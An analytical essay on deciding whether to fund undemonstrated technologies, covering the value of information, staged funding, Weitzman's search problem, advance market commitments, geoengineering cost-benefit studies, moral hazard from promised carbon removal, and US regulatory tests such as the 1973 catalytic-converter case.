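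One reply is that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out, because we have no reason to expect more of one than of the other. But having no idea which is more likely doesn't show that their chances are nearly equal, and a small difference can reverse the result. The invented device has an expected benefit that exceeds its cost by $8 billion. If it also has a 0.1% chance of causing an unforeseen $10 trillion disaster and a 0.1% chance of preventing another, the expected gain is still $8 billion. If the chance of harm is 0.2% instead, the device loses $2 billion on average. Its expected value becomes negative once the chance of harm exceeds the chance of extra benefit by more than 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,250.

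People who propose a technology look hard for its benefits but have less reason to look for its harms, so their estimate is likely to leave out more harm than benefit. Some benefits also go unnoticed, such as unplanned uses, but a few harmful unplanned uses could outweigh them by causing a catastrophe as large as the one the technology is meant to avert. This imbalance might be small, and it might not exist for a device that can be used in only one way, so it doesn't justify rejecting every new technology.

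The cancellation is harder to rely on when the stakes are larger. If the possible loss is $1 quadrillion and the other figures are unchanged, the expected benefit is about $1 trillion. But the device is still not worth building if the chance that it causes such a loss exceeds the chance that it unexpectedly prevents one by about 0.1 percentage points. The benefit-cost ratio has risen from 5 to 500, but this margin for error has hardly grown. A high ratio allows for mistakes about a project's price, but not for the possibility that the project causes the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

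A funder can narrow the range by looking for specific ways the technology might do damage, and by testing it before committing fully. NunoSempere looks for such harms in AI safety research and concludes that its total effect might be negative, because warnings that AI will be powerful may have encouraged people to build it. One response in the analysis is to fund only work with little potential for harm, such as research into how AI systems reach their outputs. But even that work draws attention to how powerful AI might become, so the restriction doesn't remove this danger.

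## Paying for research in stages and rewarding success

A funder who distrusts an estimate can pay for a small part of a project before deciding on the rest. That part may be enough to show whether the rest is worth funding, so testing a technology can be worthwhile even when building it isn't.

### Testing before building

Suppose the invented device has only a 3% chance of working, not 20%. A device that was certain to work would be worth $50 billion, so the expected benefit is now $1.5 billion, and a funder who commits the full $2 billion loses $0.5 billion on average. But suppose the first $0.1 billion pays for a test that reveals whether the device will work. The funder then spends the other $1.9 billion only in the 3% of cases where the answer is yes, and the expected gain is

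0.03 × ($50 billion − $1.9 billion) − $0.1 billion ≈ $1.3 billion

The gain comes entirely from being able to stop, which limits the loss to $0.1 billion in the other 97% of cases. The test also lowers the break-even probability from 4% to about 0.2%.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. The next table covers the case where a test is equally reliable for devices that work and devices that don't, and the funder builds only when a pass makes building worthwhile.

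| How often the test is right | Chance that a device which passes will work | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $1.34 billion |
| 90% | 22% | $1.01 billion |
| 70% | 7% | $0.36 billion |
| 60% | 4% | $0.03 billion |
| 50% | 3% | −$0.10 billion |

Even the 90% test mostly passes devices that will fail, because 97 out of 100 devices don't work and it wrongly passes about ten of those. It is still worth having, but a test that is right only half the time is no better than a coin toss, and the funder has wasted the $0.1 billion. Worse, if the developers can keep adjusting the test until the device passes, every device will pass, and a funder who treats the pass as good news is back to losing $0.5 billion on average.

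The funder also has to stop when the test fails, which is hard once a project has staff and contractors who want another try. With a perfect test, a funder who continues after half of all failures expects to gain only $0.4 billion. If the funder continues after about three-quarters of them, the expected gain falls to about zero.

### The value of information and the value of waiting

The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve the result. With a 3% chance of success and no test, the funder's best choice is to refuse, which gains nothing. With a free and perfect test, the funder expects to gain 3% of $48 billion, or $1.44 billion. The information is therefore worth $1.44 billion, which is the most the funder should pay for a separate test.

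Information that can't change the decision has no value in this sense. For the device, the value of a perfect test peaks at $1.92 billion when the probability of success is 4%, the break-even point. It falls to $200 million if the device has a 90% chance of working, because the funder would nearly always build it anyway, and to about $5 million if the chance is one in 10,000.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied similar reasoning to irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer can postpone building on a wild valley but can't undo it. Suppose the valley is worth 10 if developed, and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18 if left wild. Its average value if left wild is 9, so a simple comparison favours building now. But if the developer will know the true value in a year, they can wait and choose the better use, which is worth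 14 on average. Waiting is better unless the delay loses more than 4 in value. The extra 4 is called an option value, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Money spent on a failed device can't be recovered, which is a reason to hold some funding back. But waiting can be irreversible too, since the disaster may come first. If there is still time to finish, waiting is better than starting when costs are already falling, or when useful information will arrive without the funder's help, for example from someone else's trial. If only the project can produce that information, the funder learns nothing by waiting.

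Long development times favour starting early. Suppose a dangerous decade begins in eight years, and a working device would prevent $5 billion of expected harm in each year of it. If development takes three years, the funder can spend five years learning before it starts and lose no protection. If development takes eight years, a two-year delay loses two years of protection. At a 20% chance of success, that is an expected loss of $2 billion, as much as the device itself costs. The funder then has to start with poorer information. A cheap first stage is most useful in this case because it lets development begin without committing the whole budget.

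### Which project to explore first

A funder with several candidate projects also has to choose the order in which to fund them. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem that treats each project as a closed box. Opening a box takes money and perhaps time, and reveals a reward. The searcher can open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only the best reward. This fits cases where several technologies would do the same job.

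Weitzman's example has two possible technologies, alpha and omega, for making a product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet the best plan is to try omega first, which is worth 56.3, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

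The rule behind this gives every box a reservation price, the certain reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once she has found a reward that exceeds the reservation prices of all the boxes still closed. For a project that either fails completely or succeeds, with no delay, the formula is

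*reservation price = reward − cost ÷ success probability*

With its original 20% chance, the invented device has a reservation price of $50 billion − $2 billion ÷ 0.2, or $40 billion. Suppose a rival also costs $2 billion but has an 80% chance of delivering a benefit of $12.5 billion. Both have an expected net gain of $8 billion, but the rival's reservation price is only $10 billion. Trying the device first has an expected value of $14.4 billion, compared with $14 billion for trying the rival first, because the device's success would make the rival unnecessary, while the device would still be worth trying if the rival worked. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) similarly explains Weitzman's result by saying that the long shot goes first because the searcher learns more from its outcome about what to do next.

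This supports looking early at unlikely technologies with large payoffs, but only under quite restrictive conditions. Weitzman lists several features that his model leaves out, including deadlines, working on two projects at once, and research that a funder can abandon halfway. In his model, a project that takes longer to develop ranks lower because its reward arrives later. A deadline can reverse this, since the slow project may be impossible unless it starts now, and a funder who can afford both projects should often run them at the same time. Doval (2017) showed in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that the order can also change if people can adopt a technology without testing it.

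The model also assumes that a bad result is harmless, because the searcher can leave a disappointing box alone. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident that ends the search and destroys every reward. A 10% chance of this cuts the device's reservation price from $40 billion to $25 billion. Even $25 billion is too high if the test could do serious damage outside the laboratory, because the calculation counts only the searcher's lost rewards.

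### Paying only for success

With staged funding, the funder still has to judge which projects deserve a test. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product if someone invents it, and developers decide whether the product is worth pursuing.

A firm that expects the device to cost $2 billion and gives it a 20% chance of working needs to be promised at least $10 billion for success. On average the buyer still pays 20% of that, or $2 billion, and probably more, because firms want to be paid for bearing risk. But the firm now has a reason to estimate the odds honestly, since it loses its own money if it is too optimistic. At a 3% chance, a firm that had to commit everything at once would need $67 billion, which is more than a working device is worth. If it could run the $0.1 billion test first, it would need only about $5.2 billion.

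The buyer has to describe the product before it exists, and a vague description lets firms deliver something that qualifies but doesn't help. The buyer's promise must also be legally binding. Otherwise, once a firm has spent money on research, the buyer will be tempted to bargain the price down to the cost of production, and firms that foresee this won't start.

The best-known trial of this approach concerned vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of these vaccines for poorer countries, which buy them through the alliance Gavi. A firm that agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses, until its share of the fund ran out, and at most $3.50 a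 dose for the rest. GSK and Pfizer signed up in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India in 2020.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the programme led to more than 150 million immunised children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Dividing the fund by 700,000 gives a cost of about $2,100 per life. That estimate is right only if none of those children would have had the vaccine otherwise, and it leaves out what Gavi and the countries themselves paid per dose. If the commitment was responsible for a tenth of the lives saved, the cost is about $21,000 per life.

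How much difference the commitment made is disputed. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and the GSK and Pfizer versions were winning approval just as the commitment took effect, so it can't have led to their invention. Critics such as the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that donors were subsidising two large companies for products that already made money in rich countries. Defenders reply that the aim was to get firms to build factories for poor countries sooner. Kremer and colleagues point out that pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the rest of the world faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, but they accept that comparing two vaccines can't settle the matter. The Serum Institute's vaccine is better evidence that the commitment encouraged development, although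 direct grants also helped pay for it.

The trial therefore provides little evidence about unbuilt technology. Only about a third of the vaccine programmes that enter human trials end in approval, and the pneumococcal vaccines had almost finished those trials. The kind of promise that gets factories built sooner for a nearly finished vaccine might still fail to produce one that nobody knows how to make.

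More recent work also concentrates on factories. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), Glennerster, Snyder and Tan analyse a programme to build enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new virus appearing. It would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that, and they estimate an expected net gain of more than $400 billion. The case for paying early is that factories take too long to build once a pandemic has started, but the benefit still depends on someone finding a vaccine to make in them.

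### Bickel and Lane on reflecting sunlight

Few proposals have had higher benefit-cost ratios than cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Aircraft or guns could put reflective particles into the stratosphere, or ships could spray seawater to brighten clouds over the ocean. In 2009 the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which asks economists to compare ways of spending money on global problems, published *An Analysis of Climate Engineering as a Response to Climate Change* by Bickel and Lane. The paper put the ratio at around 25 for particles and 5,000 for clouds.

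In a standard model of climate and the economy, offsetting one watt of warming per square metre, roughly a quarter of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, would save $6.3 trillion in climate damage and the cost of emissions cuts. The costs of doing so are for equipment and its operation. Naval guns firing about two shells of particles a minute would cost $230 billion over 200 years, in present value, and a fleet of fewer than 300 spraying ships would cost $0.9 billion. The benefit-cost ratios are therefore 27 for the guns and about 7,000 for the ships. Larger programmes have lower ratios.

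Bickel and Lane call these ratios "direct" because they leave out side effects and the cost of getting countries to agree. In their one illustration of a side effect, the cooling weakens the monsoon and cuts the part of Indian farm output that depends on it by a tenth, a loss of $4.5 billion to $9 billion a year. One year's loss would be at least five times what the ships cost over two centuries. Including the loss every year, discounted the same way they discount the cost of the guns, lowers the ratio for clouds from about 7,000 to between 70 and 140. The benefits would still far exceed the costs, but a ratio that falls by a factor of 50 or more when one omitted item is included is not much use as a measurement.

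Their results also show why the benefit-cost ratio is a poor guide to timing. If the ships start work in 2055 instead of 2025, the ratio doubles to about 14,500 because the discounted cost falls so much, but the benefit drops from $6.3 trillion to $3.9 trillion. Choosing the higher ratio would give up $2.4 trillion in benefits to save less than $1 billion in costs.

The publicity left out these qualifications. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Fix The Climate* says we might cancel this century's warming for no more than $5.8 billion. That is the study's estimate for a fleet of about 1,900 ships, not counting any side effects.

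Robock (2009), in *A biased economic analysis of geoengineering*, listed other omissions: carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic, solar power stations that need direct sunlight would produce much less, and temperatures would rise faster than they are rising now if people ever stopped the cooling. He also objected that the results had no error bars, although nobody had yet brightened a cloud with sea salt. Klepper, in *What are the Costs and Benefits of Climate Engineering?*, also considers the costs and benefits essentially unknown, and expects the costs to be higher than people think.

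*Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering* (Bickel and Agrawal, 2012) responds to critics who had modelled a world that uses cooling particles instead of cutting emissions and might have to abandon them after 50 years. In the critics' model, using particles is worse than cutting emissions if the chance of abandonment exceeds about 15%, even if the particles themselves do no harm. Bickel and Agrawal changed one assumption, letting governments start cutting emissions once the cooling stops, and the threshold rose to 89%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what governments would do after abandoning the particles, which experiments with particles cannot reveal.

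### Whether a high ratio for deployment supports research

Bickel and Lane suggested spending an average of $750 million a year for ten years on research into reflecting sunlight and capturing carbon dioxide, but they didn't recommend deploying either. Pielke (2009), in *Geoengineering Give and Take*, took this as a sign that they didn't believe their own benefit-cost ratios, because anyone who believed in a ratio of 25 or 5,000 would recommend deployment at once. He also supported research, but because scientists understood so little, not because of the ratios. Bickel and Lane replied that they saw no contradiction, since side effects might still change the result and finding out would take research.

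Their reply is correct, but it means the ratio can't justify the research. Suppose harmless particles bring a net benefit of $6 trillion, roughly what Bickel and Lane estimate for the guns, and harmful ones a net loss of $20 trillion. The direct ratio is 27 in every case below, and only the chance of harm changes.

| Chance that the particles are harmful | Best choice without research | Value of finding out for certain |
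|---|---|---|
| 0% | Deploy | Nothing |
| 1% | Deploy | $0.2 trillion |
| 23% | Either | $4.6 trillion |
| 50% | Don't deploy | $3 trillion |
| 99.99% | Don't deploy | $0.6 billion |

The value of research depends on the chance that it changes the decision, so someone who fully believed the direct ratio would have no use for it. That ratio leaves out the side effects that could change the decision. The size of the stakes still matters, however, because with trillions of dollars at risk on either side, even a small chance of avoiding a mistake would justify a programme costing a few billion.

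Anne Smith, an economist who reviewed the 2009 study, tried to calculate this. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center, she added unintended consequences to the analysis and estimated the value of information from the research. She also doubted that the standard formula suits public decisions, because it uses one set of probabilities and the groups involved would assign very different ones.

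Bickel and Lane (2012), in *Climate Engineering R&D*, considered her approach but rejected it because such an analysis "does little more than formalize our perplexity". They instead estimated a ratio of about 1,000 for the research itself, assuming that it succeeds and costs $5 billion, ten times what two researchers in the field had proposed. In their scenario governments learn how much damage the cooling does and then deploy it anyway, so the ratio reflects the value of having the technology, not of learning about it. Bickel and Lane also assume that governments would otherwise hold warming to 2°C by cutting emissions alone, which in the model costs $5.7 trillion more than a milder policy. Part of the apparent return on research therefore comes from relaxing a costly target.

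Bickel and Lane say that readers who doubt the research will succeed can multiply its estimated benefit-cost ratio of 1,000 by their own probability of success. They suspect that experts on reflecting sunlight would disagree about that probability as widely as three experts who assessed research into a new type of solar cell. One of the three gave the solar cell research a 0.1% chance of success, and another gave it 64%. Multiplying by those probabilities would reduce the ratio to 1 or 640.

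A later study, *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (2024), did estimate the value of information by modeling how climate policy would change if scientists knew better how well reflecting sunlight works. Reducing that uncertainty by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, mostly through less climate damage. This is a better argument for research than any ratio for ships, because the benefit comes from improved decisions. But that benefit depends on research that can produce the knowledge and governments that act sensibly on it.

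Robock doubts that a small test could show how the particles affect the climate. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 put 1.5 million and 1 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and scientists observed the resulting clouds but detected no effect on the climate. Bickel and Lane's smallest particle programme would add about as much sulphur each year as the 2009 eruption did, so even a full-scale launch might have no detectable effect in its first year. They expect field tests to take at least five to seven years, perhaps including one at a tenth of full scale, and say that the last tests may blend into deployment. Laboratory work and computer models can still rule out bad ideas cheaply. But there is no equivalent here of the invented device's $0.1 billion test, because the experiment that would settle the main question is a large part of the project and carries some of its risks.

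Research might also be hard to stop. Robock expects a large test to create commercial interests in continuing, and *The value of information about solar geoengineering* acknowledges the risk that research creates groups that lobby for deployment against the public interest. Its estimate covers only the benefits of reducing scientific uncertainty, so a government that expects such lobbying would have to lower the estimate to account for it.

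## When a promised technology weakens protection today

A technology can do harm before anyone has tested it if people drop existing precautions because they expect it to arrive. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for taking more risk because protection is present or expected. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may take less care about where they park.

The programme to build the invented device lowers the expected loss from $100 billion to $90 billion. Suppose that people who expect the device let other protections slip, and the disaster becomes 10% more likely. The expected loss is then 0.9 × $110 billion, or $99 billion, so the programme has cost $2 billion and reduced the loss by $1 billion. It breaks even if the disaster becomes about 8.9% more likely, and beyond about 11.1% the world is in more danger than if nobody had proposed the device. An 8.9% increase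 would raise the ten-year probability of the disaster from 1% to only 1.09%, a change nobody could detect from experience.

The $99 billion leaves out the money people save by dropping precautions, and sometimes they are right to drop one. Suppose a precaution costs $6 billion, and the risk would be 10% higher without it. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm if there is no device, $9 billion if the programme is under way, and $5 billion if the device is certain to work. It is worth keeping unless the device has more than an 80% chance of working. The actual chance is 20%, so someone who drops the precaution saves $6 billion but adds $9 billion to the expected loss. People do this by mistake if they assume the device will work. They may also do it knowingly if they keep the $6 billion and others suffer the disaster.

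### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Much of the debate about this effect concerns carbon dioxide removal, which includes planting forests as well as direct air capture. Governments get much of their advice on climate targets from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Modellers choose a warming limit such as 2°C, turn it into a carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide people can still emit), and calculate the cheapest way to stay within it. If the model includes removal, people can exceed the budget for decades, as long as they remove the excess later.

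Discounting makes it more attractive to remove emissions later than to avoid them now. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $100 today, and that removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $500, which is within the range forecast for air capture as a mature industry. At a discount rate of 5%, the $500 counts as $44 today, so the cheapest plan is to emit now and remove the emissions later. At 2% it counts as $186, and the cheapest plan is to cut emissions now. Neither calculation includes the chance that removal won't work.

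Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, tested this with 168 combinations of carbon budget, discount rate and removal technology. Detailed climate models typically use a rate of 5% to 6%. For a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, lowering the rate from 5% to 2% had these effects:

| | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions above the budget, removed later | 46% of the budget | 16% of the budget |
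| Carbon price needed today, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |

The lower discount rate avoids the need to remove about 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. Emmerling and colleagues recommend it partly because it shifts much of the effort from people who will be alive in 2100 to people alive now. They add that such scenarios typically ignore the damage from climate change, so the calculation leaves out the harm from the extra warming before removal catches up.

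Using two models, Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020) found in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* that the amount by which carbon removal exceeds emissions depends largely on how modellers specify the climate target. If the limit applies only at the end of the century, the temperature can exceed it before then. According to IIASA, a research institute in Austria, exceeding the limit temporarily is the cheapest route in most scenarios. Its researchers have also tried capping the peak temperature instead.

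### Anderson and Peters's criticism

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters criticized this reliance on removal in *The trouble with negative emissions* (*Science*, 2016). They looked at 76 scenarios with at least a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The remaining carbon budget was 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the then-current rate. In many of the scenarios, the planned removal was about as large as the entire budget.

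Most of the carbon removal in the climate scenarios came from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The crops would typically need one to two times the area of India. Many scenarios assumed that BECCS would be spreading on a large scale as early as 2030, although only one large demonstration plant existed in 2016.

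Anderson and Peters point out that slower emissions cuts would do far more harm if carbon removal fails than if it works. If removal arrives as modelled, the world will overshoot the temperature limit slightly and temporarily. If it doesn't, the world will have followed a path towards something like 4°C of warming, and the people hit hardest will be poor communities that emitted little. They therefore reject the comparison with insurance and call relying on removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". They would still fund research and perhaps deployment, but they want governments to plan emissions cuts on the premise that removal will not work at scale.

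That premise amounts to a success probability of zero, which is stricter than an expected-value calculation requires, and the conclusion holds without it. In the example above, at the 5% rate, waiting saves $56 per tonne if removal works. If removal fails and the tonne does $200 of damage in today's money, waiting costs $100 more than cutting would have. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if removal has more than about a 64% chance of working, even if we ignore the damage done in the meantime. A 4% chance is enough to justify paying for the invented device, but relying on removal in place of cuts requires a much higher one. Someone who thought removal had an even chance of working could pay for the research and still refuse to slow the cuts.

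### How much removal exists

*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count of total removal as 2.2 billion tonnes a year, about 5% of emissions. Forests account for nearly all of this removal. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer methods such as BECCS and air capture removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, about a thousandth of the total. Nearly three-quarters of that was biochar, a kind of charcoal, and about two-thirds of the biochar was made from wood, using carbon that trees had captured in earlier years. BECCS removed about 0.51 million tonnes at three American plants, down from 0.61 million in 2023. One of the plants stopped injecting carbon dioxide for most of a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir.

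In *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026) asked eight teams of modellers how fast the world could cut emissions if every country took part. In the median results, total carbon dioxide removal reaches 8.8 billion tonnes a year by 2050 and 15.3 billion by 2100. The newer removal methods supply 3.5 billion tonnes of the 2050 total, about 1,700 times what they removed in 2025.

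That would take growth of about 35% a year for 25 years. The newer methods did grow by 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, so the target isn't absurd, but growth averaged only about 21% in the last two of those years. Projects in operation or under construction would bring capacity to 8.4 million tonnes in 2030, compared with about 70 million in the scenarios. Even the 8.4 million may be optimistic, because Smith and colleagues found that actual increases in recent years have reached only 20% of projected capacity.

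### A history of promises

McLaren and Markusson (2020) argue in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* that carbon removal is the latest in a series of such promises. They divide climate policy into five phases, each with its own kind of target and favoured technologies.

| Phase | Form of the target | Technologies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable concentrations of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, larger forests |
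| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a set date | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at fossil power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, with BECCS appearing in models |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total carbon budget | BECCS and other kinds of removal |
| Paris, 2015 | A temperature limit | A wider range of removal, including air capture |

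In McLaren and Markusson's account, each technology first entered the models as a cheaper way to meet the target. Governments then made slower progress than planned, until the target could not be met without the technology. The expectation of better options later also made gradual policies look sufficient. McLaren and Markusson don't think this was necessarily deliberate, since scientists and modellers may have made the promises in good faith.

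Their most direct example is carbon capture at power stations. The technology had barely got beyond research facilities, but the promise that new stations would be "ready" for it helped companies keep building them. The capture equipment didn't come, and the stations went on emitting carbon dioxide.

The rest of the history is more open to dispute. Its national examples come mainly from the UK, and its list of promises omits solar power, which became cheaper than forecasters expected. Delay could also have produced the promises, because as emissions kept rising, almost the only way for modellers to meet the targets was to add more removal later. McLaren and Markusson accept that influence ran in both directions. As quoted by the environmental magazine Ensia, they end by encouraging other researchers to examine the "potential relationship" between promises and delay, which is a weaker claim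 than that the promises caused the delay.

### Replies

Lackner (2016), in *The promise of negative emissions*, objected that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in carbon removal had slowed emissions cuts. The objection is fair, because cutting emissions is expensive and unpopular, and governments might have put it off anyway. Geoengineering Monitor (2016), a campaign site, reports that a letter defending removal compared it to a life preserver thrown to a drowning person. The comparison is a good argument for developing removal, but not for delaying emissions cuts because removal has been promised.

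Defenders also say that the world needs removal however fast it cuts emissions. Some sources, such as farming and aviation, are very hard to eliminate, and warming continues until removal balances whatever remains. Even in the fast-cutting scenarios, removal provides about 16% of the reduction in net emissions needed to reach net zero, and emissions cuts provide the rest. This is a strong reason to develop removal, but people can still rely on it too much.

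Relying too much on a promised technology can also increase how much it has to do. Gidden and colleagues found that, compared with immediate action, a ten-year delay raises peak warming by about 0.15°C and requires the newer methods to remove 16.7 billion tonnes a year by 2100 instead of 9 billion. A method that would have worked at the smaller scale may run out of land or energy at the larger one. Weaker precautions can therefore lower the technology's chance of success as well as raise the hazard. The 8.9% break-even for the invented device assumes that its chance of success stays the same.

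Modellers such as Gidden and colleagues reply that the models aren't designed to predict the future and instead show what could happen under stated assumptions, including when new technologies become available. That answers the charge that the modellers got the future wrong. But a minister who is told that warming can still be limited to 2°C may not realise that this depends on an industry that barely exists.

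Research may also reduce the danger. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of ocean iron fertilisation, which involves adding iron to the sea so that plankton absorb more carbon. Critics feared that field tests would make people complacent. Instead, more than a dozen tests cast doubt on whether the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers lost interest. A failed test gives people a reason to stop counting on an idea that might otherwise stay attractive for decades.

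### Experiments on public opinion

Researchers have tried to measure moral hazard by telling people about a climate technology and seeing whether they become less willing to support emissions cuts. The results are mixed.

Kim Wolske of the University of Chicago and colleagues told participants in an online survey of 984 American adults about carbon removal. Learning about some kinds of removal made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for policies to cut emissions. But a later study by Kaitlin Raimi, who also worked on the survey, and others found that discussing removal did not limit support for climate policy, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support*.

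*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, by Merk and Wagner, reports a much larger test, in which about 340,000 Facebook users saw advertisements from an American environmental group. In the first experiment, balanced messages about reflecting sunlight attracted about as many "likes" as messages about clean technology. The second counted newsletter sign-ups among some 91,000 users. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions, 1.32% after one that presented carbon removal as an addition to cuts, and 1.17% after one that presented it as a substitute. Sign-ups among moderates also fell by about half, while the differences among conservatives were not statistically significant.

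A third experiment, which again counted likes, had mixed results, and Merk and Wagner conclude that there is little to no support for moral hazard or its opposite. The lower sign-ups are also hard to interpret, because the "substitute" advertisement asked people to support work on removal, and a reader who cared only about cutting emissions had good reason to ignore it.

Some people respond to these technologies by wanting more protection. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had groups play a game in which they could invest in avoiding a shared climate disaster. Players invested more in cutting emissions, on average, when they could also choose to reflect sunlight. One possible reason is that spraying particles into the sky sounds alarming. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions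 Reductions* (2025) found that reading about the risks and benefits of such particles did not significantly raise or lower average support for cutting emissions in a sample of 2,509 Americans.

These experiments all measure ordinary people's reactions over a few minutes. In an online discussion of the 2025 study, one critic pointed out that research on reflecting sunlight could weaken emissions policy by other routes, such as politics and markets, even if public opinion doesn't change. The critic noted that most Americans already favour faster cuts, so public support may not decide policy. A survey would not show, for example, whether an energy company was using the prospect of carbon removal to argue for a new gas field.

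### When to expect the effect

A promised technology is most likely to weaken protection today when the same actor controls both the precaution and the promise. A government can approve a gas field this year and write carbon removal into its plan for 2050, while a Facebook user can do neither. A utility that runs reactors before there is a permanent store for their waste and an AI developer that counts on future alignment research are in a similar position to that government. By contrast, expecting a deflection system might lead a government to spend less on looking for asteroids, but it doesn't increase the number heading towards Earth.

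A promised technology weakens protection today only if the precaution is also expensive now, because people would keep a cheap one anyway. This is why the discount rate matters so much in the climate scenarios. Discounting makes a cost that falls on today's voters count for more relative to one that falls on their grandchildren.

The effect is stronger if nobody has to pay when the promised technology fails. Suppose removal in the earlier example has an even chance of working. A company that emits a tonne now and owes nothing if removal fails expects to pay half of $44, or $22. Cutting the tonne would cost it $100, so it emits. If the company also had to pay for the $200 of damage after a failure, its expected cost would be $122, and it would cut the tonne instead.

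Current climate policy is closer to the first case. Countries' pledges for carbon removal in 2050 fall 5.2 billion tonnes a year short of the amount in the most ambitious scenarios. Companies have announced more than 5 billion tonnes, but Edwards and colleagues say these announcements have little credibility and would still leave a gap of billions of tonnes. One remedy is to take a $200 deposit from a company for each tonne and return it with interest once the company has removed and stored the carbon. The company would then face the same $122, and nobody would have to sue it in 50 years.

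## Official tests for technologies not yet demonstrated

A government that counts on carbon removal in 2050 rarely has to prove that it will work. In some other fields, American officials have had to justify relying on undemonstrated technology, and courts have reviewed their reasons. The tests for car exhausts, power plants, nuclear waste and missile defence differed mainly in who had to prove what and how late anyone asked for proof.

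### Car exhausts and the catalytic converter

In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from their 1975 models by at least 90% compared with the levels allowed for 1970 models. Earlier laws had required only what was already feasible, and progress had been slow. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls. Congress now set the limit first and left the industry to find a way to meet it, an approach known as technology-forcing.

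Congress also allowed for delays in developing the technology. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for one year if a manufacturer established that the technology was not available. The agency also had to find that the manufacturer had tried in good faith, that a suspension was essential to the public interest, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated that the technology was available.

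Five manufacturers applied in 1972. Their best hope was the catalytic converter, which turns pollutants in the exhaust into harmless gases. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which cars had to comply. The EPA still refused the suspension, because it predicted that carmakers could probably comply in time. Its formula was

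*emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor*

The EPA calculated an average deterioration factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which implied that the exhaust got cleaner with use. The National Academy used a factor of 2.5. The limit was 0.41 grams per mile, so a car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass with the EPA's factor, at 0.24, and fail with the Academy's, at 0.75. General Motors had done little testing of the type of converter the EPA preferred, so the agency took emissions from General Motors cars with no converter and assumed that a device tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them.

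The manufacturers sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on the case in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The judges held that the technology didn't have to exist when the manufacturers applied and that the EPA could rely on a forecast, but they distinguished "between prediction and prophecy". The manufacturers first had to produce test results suggesting that the technology wasn't available, and the EPA then had to show that its forecasting method was reliable. The EPA had left several assumptions unexplained and given no margin of error, so the court sent the case back for a new decision within 60 days.

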